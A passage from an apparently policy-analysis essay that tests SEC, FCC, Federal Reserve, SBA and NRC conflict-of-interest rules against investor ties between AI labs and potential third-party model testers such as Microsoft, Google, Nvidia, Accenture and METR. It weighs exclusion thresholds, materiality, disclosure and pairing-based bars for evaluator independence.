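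If the rule counted computing instead of programmes, Microsoft and Google would probably both meet the supply condition for their labs. Neither comes near the 33% condition. Microsoft has about a quarter of OpenAI's equity, and the $6 billion that OpenAI owed it in June hardly changes the total. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic, but that is less than 3% of Anthropic's valuation of around $1.5 trillion. The threshold suits a local station, where one backer may supply much of the capital. The leading labs are now worth so much that almost no supplier could own or lend a third of their value. Microsoft would still count as an owner of OpenAI under the ordinary 5% rule if its shares carry voting rights.

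The ownership limits are changing. The FCC has repealed its cap on the share of the national television audience that one owner can reach, effective January 11, 2027 (Federal Register, 2026). Opponents have filed three appeals (Vermont Broadcasters, *This Week at the FCC*, 2026). The FCC is due to vote on December 17 on the local limits, which it put out for comment in its *2022 Quadrennial Regulatory Review* (2025). *FCC Sets December Vote to Update Ownership Rules for Local TV, Radio* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a plan to keep the present limits as baselines that an owner could exceed after a case-by-case review. As described, these changes leave the attribution tests alone, and the FCC would still need them to work out whether a deal exceeds a baseline.

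### Auditors and the companies they audit

An auditor does much the same job as a model tester, because outsiders rely on its judgment of a company whose inner workings they can't see. Under the SEC's rule, last amended in December 2020 according to the copy in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it couldn't be impartial. The SEC then lists relationships that fail this standard:

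- Any direct investment by the accounting firm in the company it audits, even one share or one bond. An indirect investment counts only if it is material, meaning large enough to matter.
- Most loans between the two.
- Any direct business relationship, or a material indirect one. The auditor may still buy from the company as an ordinary customer, and may provide it with professional services that the rule allows.
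- Any direct investment by the audited company in the accounting firm.

The SEC also defines affiliates more broadly than the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It counts a company with significant influence over the audited company as an affiliate, unless the audited company is immaterial to that company. Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake as one that gives it significant influence, and it gets about a tenth of its revenue from OpenAI, so OpenAI is hard to call immaterial to it. An auditor of OpenAI would therefore have to treat Microsoft as an affiliate of its client, and could lose its independence by entering a joint venture with Microsoft. The SEC's rules on the auditor's own investments in such affiliates are narrower.

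Google is less likely to be Anthropic's affiliate under this definition, since it has no voting rights or board seats there. But if Google were judging Anthropic, its direct investment would disqualify it regardless of how much influence it had.

The SEC has moved away from fixed percentages for more distant relationships. In 2019 it replaced a test of whether an auditor's lender owned 10% of the audited company with a test of whether the lender had significant influence over the company, according to the SEC's *Auditor Independence With Respect to Certain Loans or Debtor-Creditor Relationships*. The old test had counted shares that a lender held only on record as well as those it owned. The 2020 amendments were meant to focus on relationships "more likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity and impartiality", according to the Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020).

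### Contractors that advise the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear plants and hires outside engineers to help judge them, but these contractors often work for the plants' owners too. The NRC has its own conflict rule, based on a separate statute, that takes precedence over subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. NRC's *Organizational Conflicts of Interest* defines affiliates by control, as the general regulation does, but the definition matters little because the "ultimate test" is whether the contractor might be in a position "where its judgment may be biased". The rule covers planned interests as well as present ones.

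The rule comes with worked examples, and two of them deal with money that has nothing to do with the work under review:

- A contractor is finishing a two-year, $5 million analysis of a plant for the NRC. It wants to compete for a $100,000 job moving spent fuel for the plant's owner. The NRC would allow it, because the work is in a different technical area and the sum is small next to the NRC contract.
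- A contractor is building a turbine hall for a plant's owner under a five-year, $100 million contract. It bids for a $75,000 NRC contract to help inspect the same site, on matters unrelated to the turbines. The NRC would normally refuse, because the larger contract creates "the potential for financial loyalty to the utility".

The second contractor owns no part of the utility and expects only its fee from the inspection. The NRC still counts the supply contract, because it is worth more than 1,300 times as much as the inspection. GAO, by contrast, has looked for a direct financial benefit and found hopes of future business too remote to count.

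The examples also help show what to compare a financial interest with, which subpart 9.5 doesn't specify. The NRC compares the contractor's other work with the government contract and doesn't mention the contractor's total revenue. A very large engineering firm therefore couldn't argue that $100 million was insignificant to it. It also couldn't rely on a reputation for resisting temptation, which the rule treats as irrelevant.

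Another provision requires a contractor to disclose a possible conflict if it evaluates products that it has been "substantially involved" in developing or marketing for another company. This would matter a good deal for cloud providers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models.

### Three ties under the five tests

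The table shows whether each agency's rule would count the same three ties if the investor were hired to test the lab's model. The chip maker is a hypothetical company that owns a 1% nonvoting stake in a lab and sells it $10 billion of chips a year. Those sales make up a fifth of the lab's spending and 5% of the chip maker's revenue. The testing contract is worth $5 million.

| Test | Microsoft and OpenAI | Google and Anthropic | Chip maker and lab | What decides the result |
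|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBA | Possibly, if Microsoft's shares vote | No | No | Size of the voting block; 70% of receipts |
| Federal Reserve | Yes, if the shares vote | No | No | Votes combined with business; a third of equity |
| FCC | Yes, if the shares vote | No | No | 5% of votes; or 33% of equity and debt plus supply or rivalry |
| SEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any direct investment; most direct business |
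| NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Value of other work compared with the contract |

Google's shares in Anthropic were worth about $147 billion on the first day of trading, but they meet none of the three influence tests because they carry no votes and make up less than a third of the company. The Federal Reserve and the FCC each added a rule for non-voting investment after recognizing that investors can get around a test based on votes, but they set the threshold at about a third of a company. No outside investor in OpenAI or Anthropic is known to own that much.

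The chip maker's sales have no effect under the Federal Reserve's scale until it owns some voting shares. If it owned 5% of them, its sales would trigger the presumption of control, since they make up 20% of the lab's expenses and the threshold is 10%. Under both this scale and the FCC's rule, a supply contract makes a stake count for more, but it doesn't count by itself unless the supplier is also a competitor, as in the FCC's rule on programming.

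### Where the tests don't transfer

The SBA, the Federal Reserve and the FCC measure how much an investor can influence a company. Like the merger reviews, these measures provide little evidence of how much an investor gains when an AI lab does well.

The influence tests fit much better when the tester is the partly owned company. If an agency hired a testing company in which a lab had invested, the officer would want to know how much power the lab had over it. The Federal Reserve's scale would be a good guide because it covers votes, board seats, managers, contract rights and the business between the two companies. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, would be an obvious case to try it on, but the size of Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is not public.

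The Federal Reserve also measures business from the side of the company that receives the investment. If a chip maker supplies a fifth of a lab's needs, the lab depends on the chip maker. An officer worried about leniency would instead want to know how much of the chip maker's income comes from the lab. A rule could easily use that figure, but its percentages would no longer be based on the Federal Reserve's experience.

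The FCC's measure of supply is harder to apply to AI labs. Programming hours are easy to count, and a station broadcasts a fixed number each week. A lab's computing could be measured in dollars, chips or electricity, and a supplier's share would depend on the measure because the chips differ. Anthropic uses four kinds of chip and moves work between them, so a supplier's share could rise above 15% one month and fall below it the next.

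The SEC wrote its rule mainly to stop auditors from being too friendly to their clients. It barely covers an auditor that wants its client to fail, presumably because accounting firms don't usually sell the same products as the companies they audit. Google, for example, has no direct investment in OpenAI that would disqualify it from testing a GPT model, so an officer would have to rely on the SEC's general standard, which takes account of a "conflicting interest".

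The NRC's rule is the easiest to transfer, since it already applies to government contractors who give technical advice on dangerous technology. But some of its disclosure duties concern work for companies that the NRC regulates, and no federal agency regulates AI labs the way the NRC regulates power plants, so an agency adopting the rule would have to name the labs. Like subpart 9.5, the NRC's rule leaves out parties that are not contractors or bidders, so copying it would not cover unpaid tests.

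### Would a wide rule leave anyone to do the testing?

The SEC can be strict because a public company that loses one auditor can usually find another. Far fewer organizations can test a frontier model for hacking ability, and nearly all of them buy from or sell to the same small group of companies. Testers need AI chips, which mostly come from Nvidia, or have to rent them from a cloud provider. They also need access to the models, which the labs control. If any one of these ties disqualified a tester, the government might be unable to hire anyone.

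Two thresholds, applied to ten plausible testers, show roughly how serious this is. The strict threshold excludes a tester that owns shares in, is partly owned by, or trades with a frontier lab or one of the labs' main cloud or chip suppliers. The moderate threshold excludes a tester only if a stake in either direction reaches 5%, counting non-voting shares, or if a single lab provides 10% of its revenue. The 5% figure comes from the FCC and the Federal Reserve, whose 5% thresholds count only voting shares. The 10% figure also comes from the Federal Reserve, but here it applies to the tester's revenue.

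| Tester | Main tie | Strict | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About 25% of OpenAI | Out | Out |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | Out | Out |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | Out | Out |
| Scale AI | About 49% owned by Meta | Out | Out |
| Specialist cloud company (invented) | 60% of revenue from one lab | Out | Out |
| Nvidia | 0.9% of Anthropic, and 3.47% of OpenAI according to a leak | Out | Depends on its sales to each lab |
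| Goodfire | Investment from Anthropic, which may have ended | Out | Depends on the size of the stake |
| Accenture | Anthropic's evaluator and a large user of Claude | Out | In |
| METR | Access to labs' models | Almost certainly out | In |
| A national laboratory | Buys AI chips for its computers | Out | In |

The objection is right that the strict threshold probably excludes all ten. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, but it still has to get computing power from somewhere. The threshold would exclude a national laboratory for buying Nvidia chips, which is absurd because a laboratory that has already paid for its chips gains nothing from Nvidia's success.

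The moderate threshold leaves only three testers, or five if Nvidia and Goodfire fall below its limits. METR and Goodfire are small, but the national laboratories already test models for the government and have their own supercomputers. Of the five that fail, four have a large stake in a frontier lab or are companies in which a frontier lab has a large stake, and the fifth depends financially on a single lab. An officer should worry about these companies most, so losing them is a real drawback but hardly a sign that the rule is too wide.

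The moderate threshold is also too lenient in Accenture's case. The firm passes because even the whole $200 million a year that Anthropic expects to put into their arrangement would be only about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in revenue. Yet few people would want an agency to rely on Accenture's verdict on Claude.

### Materiality

One reply to the objection is to count only interests that are large enough to matter. Under the SEC's 2020 amendments, a sister company of the audited company counts as its affiliate only if both are material to the parent that controls them. SF Magazine's *SEC Updates Auditor Independence Rules* reports that Jay Clayton, the SEC's chairman at the time, defended the amendments partly on the ground that they would increase "the number of qualified audit firms" a company could choose from. The FCC gave a similar reason for limiting its equity/debt-plus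 rule to investors that also supply programmes or compete in the same market. It wanted to count the interests that caused concern without "unduly disrupting capital flow". Testing companies also need capital, and a rule that ignored size could cut off a start-up from some of its most likely backers.

It is hard to decide what an interest should be compared with when judging whether it is material. In November, Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic's shares. That is small for a company worth trillions of dollars, so a rule that compared the two would probably let Nvidia test Claude. But it is 2,000 times a $5 million testing fee, and under the NRC's approach Nvidia would normally be refused.

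Comparing a tester's interest only with the fee for the test would exclude almost any big company from almost any small contract. An officer could instead use the fee to decide whether to investigate the interest, then decide whether to exclude the tester based on how important the interest is to the company or to the division that runs the test. Accenture would then have to explain its business with Anthropic before it tested Claude, even though that business is a tiny part of its revenue.

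### Disclosure without exclusion

Agencies could also require testers to report many ties that would not disqualify them. AEF-1, the independence standard for outside evaluators, takes this approach to shares that a rival lab owns in an evaluator. Reporting is a small burden for testers, and an officer who knows about a tie can repeat the tests it was most likely to affect.

Disclosure is enough for a tie like the national laboratory's chip purchases. It helps much less with a large stake, because an officer who learns that a tester has $147 billion at risk still can't tell whether the tester tried hard enough to break the model. The NRC requires more than disclosure. An officer who finds a real or potential conflict must disqualify the bidder, avoid or eliminate the conflict, or award the contract under a waiver.

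A presumption of conflict that the tester can rebut is stricter than disclosure but milder than exclusion. The Federal Reserve gives an investor 30 days to contest a preliminary finding of control, with its contracts as evidence. An agency could likewise presume a conflict at a 5% stake and let the tester show, for example, that the stake was about to be sold or that government staff would make every judgment in the test. This would put the burden of proof on the company that has the documents, whereas a losing bidder who alleges a conflict has to produce "hard facts" about contracts it has never seen.

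### Barring only some pairings

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can hire an engineering firm for some work even if the firm has clients in the nuclear industry. In one of its examples, a firm that does seismological studies for several utilities may still map part of the Appalachians for the NRC, because none of the utilities' sites is in the area. Until the job is finished, the contract bars the firm from taking on work that would create a conflict.

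An agency could do the same with AI testers and bar Accenture from testing Claude while letting it test Gemini. But labs compete with one another much more directly than power plants in different regions do. If the agency barred a tester only from judging the lab it had a tie with, Google could test GPT models and Amazon could test Gemini, and both would be among the clearest conflicts. When a tester has a large tie to one lab, the ban also has to cover that lab's rivals.

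A tie to one lab usually gives a tester a weaker motive to bias its report on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five labs and that a harsh report on one cuts its value by $4 billion and adds $1 billion to each of the others. A tester that owns 10% of Lab A would lose $400 million from a harsh report on Lab A and gain $100 million from one on Lab B. Both sums are far larger than a $5 million fee, so the agency should bar the tester from testing either lab. If the tester owned 0.5% of Lab A, it would lose $20 million from a harsh report on Lab A and gain $5 million from one on Lab B, which is no more than the fee. The agency could reasonably bar it from testing Lab A and let it test Lab B.

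Pairings would therefore help where stakes are small or supply contracts modest, and would return some useful testers to the list. Goodfire might be able to test every lab but Anthropic if the stake linking the two turned out to be small. Pairings would not return Microsoft, Google or Amazon, because their stakes are too large and they sell their own models.

In the remaining cases, the NRC allows a waiver only if the work is vital, no contractor without a conflict can do it satisfactorily, and the NRC can neutralize the conflict by reviewing and supervising the work. One of its examples is a firm with many utility clients that was the only technically acceptable bidder for work on protecting plant workers' breathing. The NRC must also put the justification for each waiver in its public document room. If an agency had to let Google test a GPT model, the same requirement would let OpenAI read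 the justification.
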